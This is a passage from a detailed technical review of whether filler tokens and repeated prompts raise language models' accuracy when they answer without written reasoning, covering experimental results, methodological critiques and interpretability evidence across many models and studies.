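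The type of filler mattered little for Opus 4.5. Almost all types raised its accuracy and none lowered it, although random tokens helped only on arithmetic. The type mattered far more for Qwen3-235B. Every type helped it on a third task, counting the variables in a short piece of code, but none helped on arithmetic. On multiplication, the effect depended on the filler and the number of solved examples. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy in zero-shot prompts but were among the best fillers with ten examples, while the fillers that had helped most in zero-shot prompts lowered accuracy with ten examples.

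The reversal makes some sense, because a string of digits right after a multiplication problem could be mistaken for part of the problem, and ten examples with the same string show the model that it isn't. Word lists don't cause this confusion. If this explanation is right, the zero-shot ranking mostly reflects how badly each filler disrupts the model's interpretation of the prompt. Another zero-shot multiplication result supports this explanation, since the gain from counting persisted even when Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from attending to the question.

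The ranking with ten examples deserves less weight. At 100 tokens of filler, the 17 types raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points. Twelve types helped and five hurt, and the standard deviation between types was only 1.2 points, so sampling noise could account for much of the order. At another filler length, all 17 types helped, by an average of 2.1 points. But every comparison used the same score without filler, so if that score happened to be low, all 17 types would appear to help. An experimenter who tries many fillers and reports the best will also overstate the gain.

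For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero, but the model was writing long replies instead of using the short answer format.

### The thirty-point gain of Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 appears to gain 30 points on arithmetic, nearly three times as much as any other model. The largest improvement Baherwani and colleagues claim in their summary is 13 points. They do not treat the Opus 4.6 result as clean because the model often ignored the instruction to answer immediately. They prevented this for most models by starting the reply with "Answer:", but Anthropic does not allow that for Opus 4.6. When the prompt called for counting, the model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies. They discarded those replies and calculated accuracy from the rest.

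Discarding replies that contain written reasoning raises the score if the model tends to reason on the harder problems. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy, and that when the model answers immediately it gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, for an accuracy of 50%. If it now writes out reasoning on nine tenths of the hard problems and the experimenter discards those replies, accuracy on the remaining problems is 83%, even though the model is no better at arithmetic.

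Baherwani and colleagues report a margin of error of 3.1 points for the 91.7%, which is about what 80 replies would give. The margin for the score without filler corresponds to roughly 400. The two scores therefore come from small, different selections of the 1,000 problems, and the comparison loses the advantage of using the same problems for both.

Results from Opus 4.5 show how large this selection bias can be, because its replies can be made to start with "Answer:". With filler but without that prefix, the model reasoned in 61% of replies and scored 67.4% on the rest, 21.6 points above its score without filler. With both filler and the prefix, it almost never reasoned and scored 57.0%, so about half of the apparent gain came from selection.

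For multiplication, the margins of error for Opus 4.6 are consistent with a nearly full set of 1,000 replies, so its gain of 7.1 points is much more believable. The gain is also in the same range as those of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

Greenblatt's way of handling Gemini replies that contain unwanted reasoning has the opposite bias. Counting these replies as wrong lowers the score, while discarding them usually raises it. If filler changes how often the model reasons, filler's effect on accuracy is hard to interpret under either rule.

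### Small models

Filler can help small models too, although the Haiku models showed no clear gain. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. The filler consisted of 16 to 8,192 spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes or special PAD symbols from the tokenizer. The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained most, by up to 12.4 points, and kept improving up to 256 tokens. Qwen2.5-14B gained little, and the 32-billion-parameter version had small but steady gains.

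Jang and colleagues conclude that filler makes up for the small model's limited capacity, but their experiments leave room for other explanations. The prompts were zero-shot, and the model's answer was the option letter with the highest probability. A weak model may be biased towards one letter whatever the question, and any change to the prompt that weakens this bias would raise its score without better reasoning. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of filler type and length. Above 1,024 tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give.

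Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, tried to teach a small model to use filler and failed. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on worked solutions in which filler replaced 25% to 90% of the reasoning, and made it answer immediately after up to 1,024 filler tokens. Over six benchmarks, it scored about two points lower than with no filler. The model mixes attention with recurrent layers, the kind of architecture in which filler should, in theory, be especially powerful.

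A modified version did learn to use filler. Cai and colleagues gave it an extra residual stream whose final state at each token becomes the starting state at the next, so every filler token adds a sequential step. After the same training, it gained 10 points over the six benchmarks and went from 21% to 40% on GSM8k. The gain disappeared when they set the carried state to zero at the filler positions. In ordinary models, filler adds only parallel positions, which seem to help a model of this size very little. The result is only suggestive because it comes from a single training run.

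### Which models, tasks and doses show uplift

The evidence that filler raises accuracy is strongest for Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models from version 4 onwards, for which both Greenblatt and Baherwani et al. found gains of roughly 3 to 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gain similar amounts on arithmetic. The open-weight models gain on some tasks but not others. OpenAI's models show little or no gain in either study.

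General ability does not explain this pattern well. Without filler, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B solve about the same share of Greenblatt's competition problems, 30.2% and 31.6%, but counting to 300 adds 5.3 points for Sonnet 4 and only 1.1 for Qwen3. The difference presumably comes from training, but the developers have not published enough about it for outsiders to identify the cause.

Published filler results for models released since July 2026 are hard to find. In an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model probably gets a limited benefit from filler, like other recent Claude models, but gave no figures. The usual tests may also now be too easy. GPT-5.5 already solves nearly all the arithmetic and multiplication problems without filler, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the newer GPT-6 Astra close to the ceiling of a broader set of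 immediate-answer tasks. If filler didn't raise scores on such tests, that would not show whether these models can use it.

Filler doesn't help on tasks that are far too hard for the model either. It helps mostly when the model already gets a fair share of the answers right and the work splits into parts, as in multiplication or in adding facts. The gain is also much smaller than the gain from written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solves 51% of the competition problems with filler, but 90.6% when it can write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning first.

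In Claude models, filler that counts to 30 gives most of the accuracy gain, and filler that counts to between 100 and 300 gives nearly all of it. Extending the count to 1,000 adds little and sometimes lowers accuracy by a few points. Typos add few tokens, so the range below 30 matters most for them. The curve for Opus 4.5 starts steeply, so some gain in that range is plausible, but Greenblatt did not test any count between zero and 30.

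## What models do with filler tokens internally

Some models store intermediate results at the positions of filler tokens and use them in their answers. Brauer and colleagues showed this for two open-weight models by reading numbers out of the residual streams at a row of dots, and by swapping the contents of the dots between questions. However, Baherwani and colleagues found a gain from filler tokens that persisted when the filler positions could not attend to the question, so a gain alone does not show that a model did extra work on the question.

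### Four possible causes of uplift

The most important possibility for prompt experiments is that the model does part of the computation for a question at the filler positions. If so, the filler has to come after the question, and the uplift should disappear when an experimenter stops the filler positions from attending to the question.

Filler could also help even if the model does no useful computation on it. Attention weights sum to one, so each added token takes some weight away from the others, and filler between the question and the answer moves the two further apart. Either change might happen to improve the model's answers.

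The extra tokens might also shift the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, in a way that helps with any question. If so, an experimenter should be able to get the same gain by shifting the activations directly, without adding tokens.

Or the filler might be a cue that changes how the model answers, for instance by making it more likely to reply in the right format. If so, its effect should depend on the wording of the prompt and on whether solved examples already show the format.

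If changed attention, shifted activations or a cue is the cause, filler could help even when its positions cannot attend to the question.

### Gains on four kinds of short problem

Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Each prompt had filler between the question and the place for the answer, and included five solved examples that also contained filler. The scores with filler are for filler lengths that worked well.

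| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 2*cad* − 29, where *cad* = 2*bec* − 21 and *bec* = 50 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

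In the last example, the model has to start from 50, compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and ignore several irrelevant variables. Kimi K2 got slightly easier equations, so the two models' scores in that row are not comparable.

Filler changes many more answers than the three-point net gain on two facts suggests. With counting as filler, DeepSeek V3 got 135 of 1,500 problems right that it had got wrong without filler. The significance level that Brauer and colleagues report implies that roughly 80 others went from right to wrong.

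Reasoning training does not remove the effect. When Kimi K2.5, a successor that Moonshot trained to write out its reasoning, had to answer immediately, filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. It also gained when it wrote the filler itself. In the 927 of 1,300 attempts that followed the required format, its accuracy on equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen3 480B gained four points on letters and nothing on addition.

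*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported no clear gain from filler for DeepSeek V3 on arithmetic, but the model solved only 17% of those problems without filler. Brauer and colleagues used shorter problems, on which the model may more often be close to a correct answer when the filler begins.

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled numbers or letters worked less well. With scrambled filler, accuracy on the one-fact task levelled off about 10 points lower, which cancels more than half of the gain. Jang and colleagues found an even larger difference between ordinary spaces and full stops, which often helped, and the tokenizer's special PAD symbols. More than 64 PAD symbols severely lowered accuracy in every model they tested except Llama-3.1-8B. Extra positions are evidently not enough if the tokens in them disrupt the model. The fragments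 of a misspelled word are also irregular, so they may be closer to the scrambled filler than to the dots.

Filler before the question did not improve performance on any of the four tasks. This counts against a general shift in activations as the explanation, since such a shift should also help when the filler comes first. The distance between the question and the answer could still matter, because filler before the question does not change it.

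### How information moves through the dots

To find out what happens at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues first measured how the position that produces the answer divides its attention among the parts of the prompt. With or without filler, between 70% and 90% goes to the instructions and the solved examples, leaving about a fifth for everything else.

Without filler, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer position to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler dots, it drops to between 3% and 4% in that layer, and the dots receive 13% if there are ten of them or 18% if there are a hundred. In the middle layers, 5% to 12% of the dots' attention goes to the question. About a fifth of the late dots' attention goes to earlier dots.

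For the sum of tungsten and carbon, the attention weights suggest that the dots take in the names of the two elements, and the answer position then takes most of what it needs from the dots. But attention weights show only which tokens each position attends to. Models are known to put spare attention on tokens that contribute almost nothing, and the dots could be such tokens.

### Reading numbers out of the residual stream

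The logit lens is a way to check what a residual stream contains. After its last layer, a model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this same step to the residual stream after a middle layer, giving the scores the model would produce if it stopped there.

The lens turns a dot's residual stream after layer 51 into about 129,000 scores, and Brauer and colleagues kept only the scores for numbers. If the highest-scoring number is 74 or 6, the dot holds one of the two facts.

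They did this for 1,000 two-fact problems with ten dots, of which DeepSeek V3 solved 244. Among those 244, the first fact was clearest at the label "Filler:" just before the dots, where it was the top number in 79% of cases. The second fact was clearest at one of the dots, where it came top in 58% of cases. The sum came top in 88.5% of cases at the answer position, one layer before the end. Without filler, the sum was again clear at the answer position, but the two facts were weaker and not spread across positions in the same way.

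The sum is expected to appear at the answer position in a late layer, since the model is about to output it, so the failures are more informative. Brauer and colleagues pooled the readings from all the filler positions and found the sum among the two strongest numbers in 22% of the problems the model solved and 2% of those it got wrong. Both facts were in the top two more often in the failures (55%) than in the successes (34%), because the sum less often took one of the two places. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. When they failed, both models had mostly recalled the two numbers but failed to add them. This may be why filler helps DeepSeek V3 so little with two facts, if the dots provide room for recall but the addition has to happen in the last few layers.

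The equations give the best evidence that the dots hold results the model has worked out. In the example above, the intermediate value, 79, is not in the prompt. Across 1,824 correctly solved problems, each problem's intermediate value was among the five strongest numbers at the dots 95% of the time. When Brauer and colleagues compared each problem with the readings from a different one, the rate fell to 1%. So the readings are specific to the question and cannot simply be copied from it.

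These equations form a chain of dependent steps. Extra positions should not be able to lengthen that chain, and the lens suggests that they don't. With filler, the chain's values appear in the same order from lower to higher layers as without it, but at many positions instead of one. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

*Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* describes how a model could still save steps by computing the next step for every likely result in parallel, then discarding the ones it does not need. There is little sign of this in the equations. When the middle value was not the strongest number, the strongest was usually another value from the correct chain, and it was unrelated to the problem only 5% of the time. A more likely reason for the gain is that the chain already fits within the model's roughly 60 layers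 but often goes wrong, for example because the model picks up the wrong variable, and that more positions make such errors less damaging.

The logit lens detects only contents that correspond to words or numbers in the vocabulary, so Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate results have names. The lens is also unreliable in early layers, so they relied mainly on the upper half of the model. Most of the analysis used compressed 4-bit copies of the models, but a check on two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3 at its native precision gave nearly the same results.

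### Transplanting the filler between questions

A number can be present at a dot without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues swapped the filler's contents between pairs of questions.

Suppose one prompt asks for tungsten plus carbon (80) and another asks for iron plus carbon (32). The experimenters run the model on both and save the KV caches. They then replace the keys and values at the filler dots in every layer of the tungsten cache with those from the iron cache, leaving the tungsten question unchanged. The model answers from this mixed cache. If the dots contributed nothing specific to the question, the answer would not move towards 32.

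Over 405 such pairs with 50 dots, the answer to the other question rose from about 88th to 18th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The lens had found the first fact at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 moved the other answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 for all 53, while transplanting only the remaining 41 moved it by 12. Results for the second fact were similar, with 16 positions accounting for 85% of the effect.

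However, the other question's answer rarely rose far enough in rank for the model to give it. Even with all 53 positions transplanted, this happened in only 7.4% of the pairs for the first fact and 2.8% for the second. The largest effect was on the one-fact task with 100 dots, where the other answer rose from 96th to 11th place and the model gave it 13% of the time. On the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs, but to the other question's answer in just 6%. In most of the other cases, it only disrupted the calculation.

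Such low rates are not very surprising, because the original question is still in the cache. The answer position can attend to it directly, and so has two conflicting sources. The transplants show that the model uses what is at the dots, but not how much of the uplift comes from it, since a model may rely on the dots for answers that it would have got right without them. DeepSeek V3 also gains least on two-fact addition, the task with the most detailed internal evidence.

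### Uplift without access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues studied the internals of a different model, Qwen3-235B, and their results were less clear-cut. They used the variable-counting task for most of their experiments. They compared a filler that helped a lot, a list of animals, with one that helped only a little, the Fibonacci numbers. Both were 100 tokens long and came with ten solved examples.

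The order of the filler mattered. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animals alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. If the model merely needed more positions, the order should make no difference. The first few words may act as a cue that sets how the model treats the rest. The model may also start useful computation at the earliest filler positions, where Brauer and colleagues found the first fact.

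In another experiment, they copied the residual streams from the animal positions into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. They calculated how much of the difference in accuracy between the two fillers this recovered.

| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recovered | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

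Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit emerges in early layers, but the early figures are weaker evidence than they look. At layer 0 the residual stream is still close to the token's own vector, so copying it is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals and letting the remaining layers process them. The decline at later layers is stronger evidence, because a change at layer 60 can affect only what other positions take from the filler in the layers above it. Since changes from layer 70 upwards no longer help, the useful information must already have reached the answer position, mostly between layers 30 and 70. That is compatible with a relay like the one in DeepSeek V3.

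They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct answer from the average residual stream over the filler. With five possible answers, guessing would be right 20% of the time. At layer 75, the probe was right 70% of the time with animals as filler, 55% with Fibonacci numbers, and 56% with no filler. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/150, which suggests about 150 test problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The 15-point gap between animals and Fibonacci numbers is less likely to be noise. It shows that the animal positions hold information about the answer, but not whether the model uses that information.

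The strongest evidence against models doing question-specific work at filler positions comes from four-digit multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues changed the attention mask so that these positions could not attend to anything before the filler, which made the computation there the same for every problem. In a zero-shot prompt, accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with counting filler and 60.7% with counting filler and the mask, so nearly the whole gain remained.

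A further set of runs blocked only the final question. For counting in a zero-shot prompt, accuracy was 42.1% without filler, 50.4% with filler, and 49.5% with both filler and the block. For random numbers after ten solved examples, the corresponding figures were 63.9%, 67.0% and 67.5%. The zero-shot baseline is 15 points lower than in the first set of runs, so the set-ups must have differed, but the comparison within each set gives the same result. The gains after ten examples are only about three points, close to what noise could produce.

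Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may redistribute attention or have an effect through position. It may also act as a cue, particularly without examples, where a row of numbers might prompt the model to reply with a number. In another experiment, they told Qwen3-235B to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. This is easy to check, because a product is odd only when both factors end in an odd digit. Without filler, the model never followed the instruction. With counting to 100 as filler, it wrote "N/A" for 98.8% of the odd products, but its accuracy on the problems that called for a number fell substantially. This jump looks more like a change in how the model responds than in how much it can compute.

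The same test on Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. Filler raised the share of odd products that the model answered with "N/A" from 33.5% to 44.5%, without reducing accuracy on the other problems. The model may have used the extra positions to check the digits, or the filler may have made it more likely to apply the rule.

### Meaningless tokens before the question

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain a gain from filler without appealing to extra computation at the filler positions. They inserted a row of slashes between the system prompt and the question. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and wrote out their solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.3% to 74.6%. All six models improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

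Because the slashes come before the question, the causal mask prevents the model from working on the question at those positions. The slashes can only affect the computation at later positions. Shi and colleagues argue that this effect is simple, at least in the first layer, because identical slashes have nearly identical value vectors. If the slashes together receive 10% of the attention from a word in the question, the attention output for that word is 0.9 times what it was without them, plus 0.1 times their shared value vector.

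According to Shi and colleagues' analysis, this push spreads out the activations in the next part of the layer, so that fewer are close to zero and more are large. Digits, operators and conjunctions have an unusually high share of activations near zero, so the researchers suspect that the shift strengthens tokens that matter for reasoning.

They tested this by leaving out the slashes and changing the activations directly. Their module finds activations near zero in the first layer and moves some of them away from zero by random amounts.

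| Model and test | Unchanged | With slashes | With shifted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The gains are similar in size, but they are all so small that this is weak evidence of a common cause. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points. Llama's baseline score on MATH-500 is 41.8%, 43.0% or 35.4% in different parts of the paper, a wider range than any of the effects. The module also has settings that help only within certain ranges, which makes it possible to pick a favourable result. The slashes may not be representative either, since question marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 72.4% to 69.6% even at the best of the several lengths Shi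 and colleagues tried.

Their results on placement seem to contradict those of Brauer and colleagues. Slashes helped only when placed between the system prompt and the question. On MATH-500, they lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 69.6% at the very start of the input, to 51.2% at a random place, and to zero at the end.

The zero occurred because the model kept repeating the slashes instead of solving the problem, so this result does not test whether a model can compute at positions after the question. Brauer and colleagues avoided this failure by ending each prompt with a label for the answer and including solved examples in which an answer follows the filler.

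The gains from filler before the question are also compatible with Brauer and colleagues finding none. Unlike a model that must answer at once, a model that writes a solution of several hundred tokens already has plenty of positions to work with, and a slight change to its first layer may send the solution down a different path. The effect of length also differs between experiments. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy dropped sharply when the row of slashes grew too long, within a range of 70 tokens, whereas DeepSeek V3 kept its gain on the one-fact task with 100 to 500 filler tokens.

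### Which explanation fits which task

The best explanation for the gains on facts and equations in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 is that the models process the question at the filler positions. The gains require the filler to come after the question, the filler positions hold values specific to each problem, and changing those values affects the answer. Brauer and colleagues did not report a test that blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. On the equations, that test would show how much of the 30-point gain depends on this processing.

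The Claude models are probably similar, but outsiders cannot inspect their residual streams. In Opus 4.5, filler helped only when it came after the question, and calling it "distractor tokens" in the instructions did not change the gain, which is hard to reconcile with the filler acting as a cue. These tests don't rule out that the greater distance between question and answer helps, although it would be odd for a model to benefit from distance alone.

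Qwen3-235B's gains need a different explanation for each task. On multiplication, the gain does not depend on access to the question, and the experiments cannot show whether it comes from changed attention or a cue. On variable counting, the probe results suggest real computation, while the effect of word order suggests a cue, and both may contribute. For the small models that Shi and colleagues tested, the placement of the slashes rules out computation on the question at those positions. A shift in activations could explain those models' gains, but the gains have not been shown to exceed the variation between runs.

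## Why repeating a prompt helps

Repeating a prompt adds positions after the question, as filler does, but it also lets the model read the prompt again with every word already available. In most of the models and tasks researchers have tested, the second reading explains most of the gain. The clearest exceptions are Anthropic's larger recent models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gain nearly as much on arithmetic from a row of filler numbers as from extra copies of the problem.

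### What a second copy can read

One multiple-choice item asks which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound: oxygen and nitrogen in air, sodium and chlorine in salt, hydrogen and oxygen in water, or nitrogen and hydrogen in ammonia. Suppose the prompt lists these options before the question. The causal mask prevents the option tokens from attending to the question, which could be about colour or price instead, so the model can store only a general description of each option at those positions. The answer position can attend to the whole prompt, but it has to compare the question with all four descriptions by itself, in a limited number of layers.

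If the prompt appears twice, the options in the second copy can attend to the question in the first. The model can then compute at each option whether that option is a mixture, and at the answer position it only has to find the one that is.

The second copy also adds several dozen tokens, all after the first copy of the question. An experimenter can test the effects of rereading and of the extra tokens separately. Moving the question before the options lets the model process the options with the question already in context, without adding any tokens, while a row of dots adds tokens but no text to reread.

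### Seven models on seven benchmarks

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models prompts that contained each query twice in a row, and asked them to answer without reasoning (*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Five of the seven benchmarks were public tests of science, general knowledge and mathematics. Three of these five are multiple-choice, and each model took them once with the question first and once with the options first, which makes ten tests per model and 70 in all.

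Repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition made no difference, only about seven tests would meet it by chance, and about half of those would be losses. The 70 tests include 14 on two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to demonstrate the benefit of repetition. All seven models gained strongly on both tasks, so the 56 tests on public benchmarks probably account for 33 of the 47 gains.

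One of the two tasks, NameIndex, lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 21.33% of these questions correctly with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. The model processes the first copy of the list before it reaches the question, so nothing yet indicates which name it will need. When it processes the second copy, the question is already in the KV cache, so it can pick out the 25th name as it goes through the list.

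The multiple-choice results fit the same explanation. Repeating the prompt helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it, where the option tokens could already attend to the question.

A third copy of the prompt often produced another large gain on NameIndex and on the other custom task, which asks which item in a list falls between two given items. Every word in the second copy could already attend to the whole prompt, so reading order alone doesn't explain this gain. The third copy may help because the model can use what it computed while processing the second, or because the added positions allow more computation.

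When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Every token of written reasoning can already attend to the whole prompt, and models often start their reasoning by restating the question. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition did not lengthen their replies, so they did not gain by writing more before they answered.

### What the padding control excludes

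Leviathan and colleagues also tested whether length alone could produce the gains. They padded the query with full stops until it was as long as the repeated prompt and added the sentence "Ignore these periods (they are irrelevant) and answer the above question". Accuracy did not improve. They take this as proof that the gains come from repeating the prompt and not from making it longer.

For these models and tests, the control, which added dots after the query, is good evidence against the idea that any extra text would raise scores. Scores did not rise, even though dots also change the model's attention and activations. The causal mask does not explain this result, because the dots came after the query and their positions could attend to all of it.

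The control is weaker evidence about the effect of length in general, because the seven models may not have been able to use dots for extra computation. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found gains from filler under quite different conditions.

| | Leviathan and colleagues | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17, up to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | multiple choice, list lookup, mathematics | arithmetic, competition mathematics |
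| Solved examples | none in the printed prompts | ten |
| Wording about the extra tokens | irrelevant; ignore them | extra space to process the problem |
| Effect of the extra tokens | no improvement | clear gain on arithmetic for 5 models |

The choice of models alone may explain the disagreement. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 were tested in both studies, and filler did not significantly improve their performance on Greenblatt's arithmetic. None of the five models that did improve was among the seven in the padding control.

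The effect of filler also depends on the task. The dots did not help DeepSeek V3 in the padding control, but filler nearly doubled its accuracy on Brauer and colleagues' systems of equations. A padding control on those equations would have led to the opposite conclusion about the same model.

When the prompt has no solved examples, dots may also disrupt the model enough to hide a benefit, as random numbers apparently did for Qwen3-235B on multiplication. An average effect of zero could therefore be a small gain cancelled by a small loss.

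A model that perfectly followed the instruction to ignore the dots would lose any useful computation done at those positions. The wording probably matters less than this suggests, since Opus 4.5 gained just as much from filler when Greenblatt called it "distractor tokens". But that result is from a single model, and calling tokens a distraction is weaker than telling the model to ignore them.

It is also unclear how many tokens the padding added, because Leviathan and colleagues do not say whether they matched the prompts in characters or in tokens. Many tokenizers have single tokens for long runs of full stops. If each token covers 16 full stops, 400 of them could be only 25 tokens, while a second copy of a 400-character prompt would be about 100.

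Even when the padding exactly matches the repeated text in length, a model may not be able to compute equally well at dots and at repeated words. At a second copy of the word "tungsten", the residual stream starts with the vector for tungsten, so the model can look up the atomic number just as it would at the first copy. At a dot, it first has to fetch the word through attention. A model that has never learned to use dots might still use the extra positions in a second copy, and comparison with the padding control would make that gain look like an effect of repetition rather than length.

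### Renewed reading without added tokens

Letting words attend to more of the prompt while keeping the number of tokens the same isolates the second reading more cleanly. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) did this with 21 open-weight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which answered four-option questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, about the same as with no passage at all.

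The causal mask explains the drop, because BERT and similar models, which have no such mask, scored the same in both orders. Forgetting does not explain it, because the models whose scores dropped could still repeat the options correctly about 95% of the time.

Ok and Lee then tried to repair the passage-last prompt in two ways. First, they repeated the options after the passage, which adds tokens. Separately, they ran the same item in the better order, with the passage before the options, and copied the vectors at the option tokens from the middle and upper layers. They then used these to replace the option vectors in the passage-last run. This gives the model option vectors that already contain information from the passage, without adding tokens.

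| Prompt | LogiQA | SciQ | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 39.1% | 94.2% | 74.3% | 69.5% | 69.3% |
| Passage last | 32.9% | 86.9% | 49.6% | 48.8% | 54.5% |
| Passage last, option vectors replaced | 35.2% | 87.6% | 62.2% | 56.9% | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated | 35.6% | 91.8% | 63.6% | 59.7% | 62.8% |

Replacing the vectors recovers 6.0 points and repeating the options recovers 8.2, so rereading can produce most of the gain without added positions. Putting the passage first, which also adds no tokens, gains 14.7 points. The extra positions could explain the remaining 2.2 points, but repetition also puts the options right next to the answer, and replacement leaves the lower layers unchanged. The difference is largest on SciQ, where replacement gains less than one point and repetition gains almost five.

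In a third intervention, Ok and Lee stopped the options from attending to the passage in the passage-first prompt, and accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.5%. That is well below the 54.5% for the passage-last prompt, where the options cannot attend to the passage either. Part of the drop must therefore come from disruption caused by the intervention itself, so the result is less informative than it looks.

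All the models in these experiments were small, and models of this size get little reliable benefit from filler. The results show that rereading the prompt is enough to produce a large gain, but not how much of the gain would come from rereading and how much from extra computation in a model that can use filler.

### Earlier tests of repeated questions

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) proposed both explanations in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, well before anyone tried to separate them. They gave models the question, the phrase "Read the question again:" and then the question a second time. They argued that this devotes more computation to the input and lets each word in the second copy attend to the whole question, including the words that come after it.

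Across 14 datasets, most scores rose by a few points. On GSM8K, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 went from 19.5% to 24.8% when it answered directly and from 59.0% to 61.6% when it reasoned step by step. An attention map from Llama 2 shows words in the second copy attending to later words in the first, as the re-reading explanation requires. The map does not show how much of the gain depends on this attention.

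Some of the gain may come from the phrase between the copies. With step-by-step reasoning, ChatGPT scored 78.8% on GSM8K with one copy, 79.4% with two plain copies and 80.6% with two copies and the phrase between them. The difference between the last two scores is only 16 problems out of 1,319, so it could be noise.

Xu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at two or three copies and then fell. This fits the re-reading explanation, since the second copy already has access to everything, but the benefit of filler also levels off, so the peak does not distinguish between the two explanations. Many exact copies can also have an effect of their own. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on a block of identical words followed by the start of a new sentence. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probability that the sentence would continue with the repeated word fell from 22% after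 three copies to 6.5% after thirty. Repeating one word is very different from repeating a prompt, but the result shows that extra copies need not keep adding to the effect of earlier ones.

Tasks that need a label for every word, such as marking the names in a sentence, seem to behave differently. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that each further copy of the text improved performance on these tasks, and hypothesizes that extra copies give the model more capacity to process each word. Added computation is a plausible explanation for the gains beyond two copies, since two copies already give every word access to the whole text.

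*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) found that repeating the question had no significant effect. It tested five models with the question given one, three or five times, on 500 items from each of three reading datasets. The largest gain was six points, for Llama 3.1 8B on questions without a passage.

This result is easier to reconcile with Leviathan and colleagues' findings than it first appears, even though both studies tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3. Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question. In their main set-up the passage came first, so a single copy of the question could already attend to all of it. The extra copies added positions but did not let the models process the passage again, and performance did not improve.

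Putting the question both before and after the passage did not help either, which is harder to explain, because the passage's tokens could then attend to the question. Perhaps the models could process the passage well enough without seeing the question first. On SQuAD, the two larger models already scored about 98%, so they had little room to improve. With 500 questions per dataset, the study could also have missed a real gain of two or three points.

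### Repeating part of the prompt

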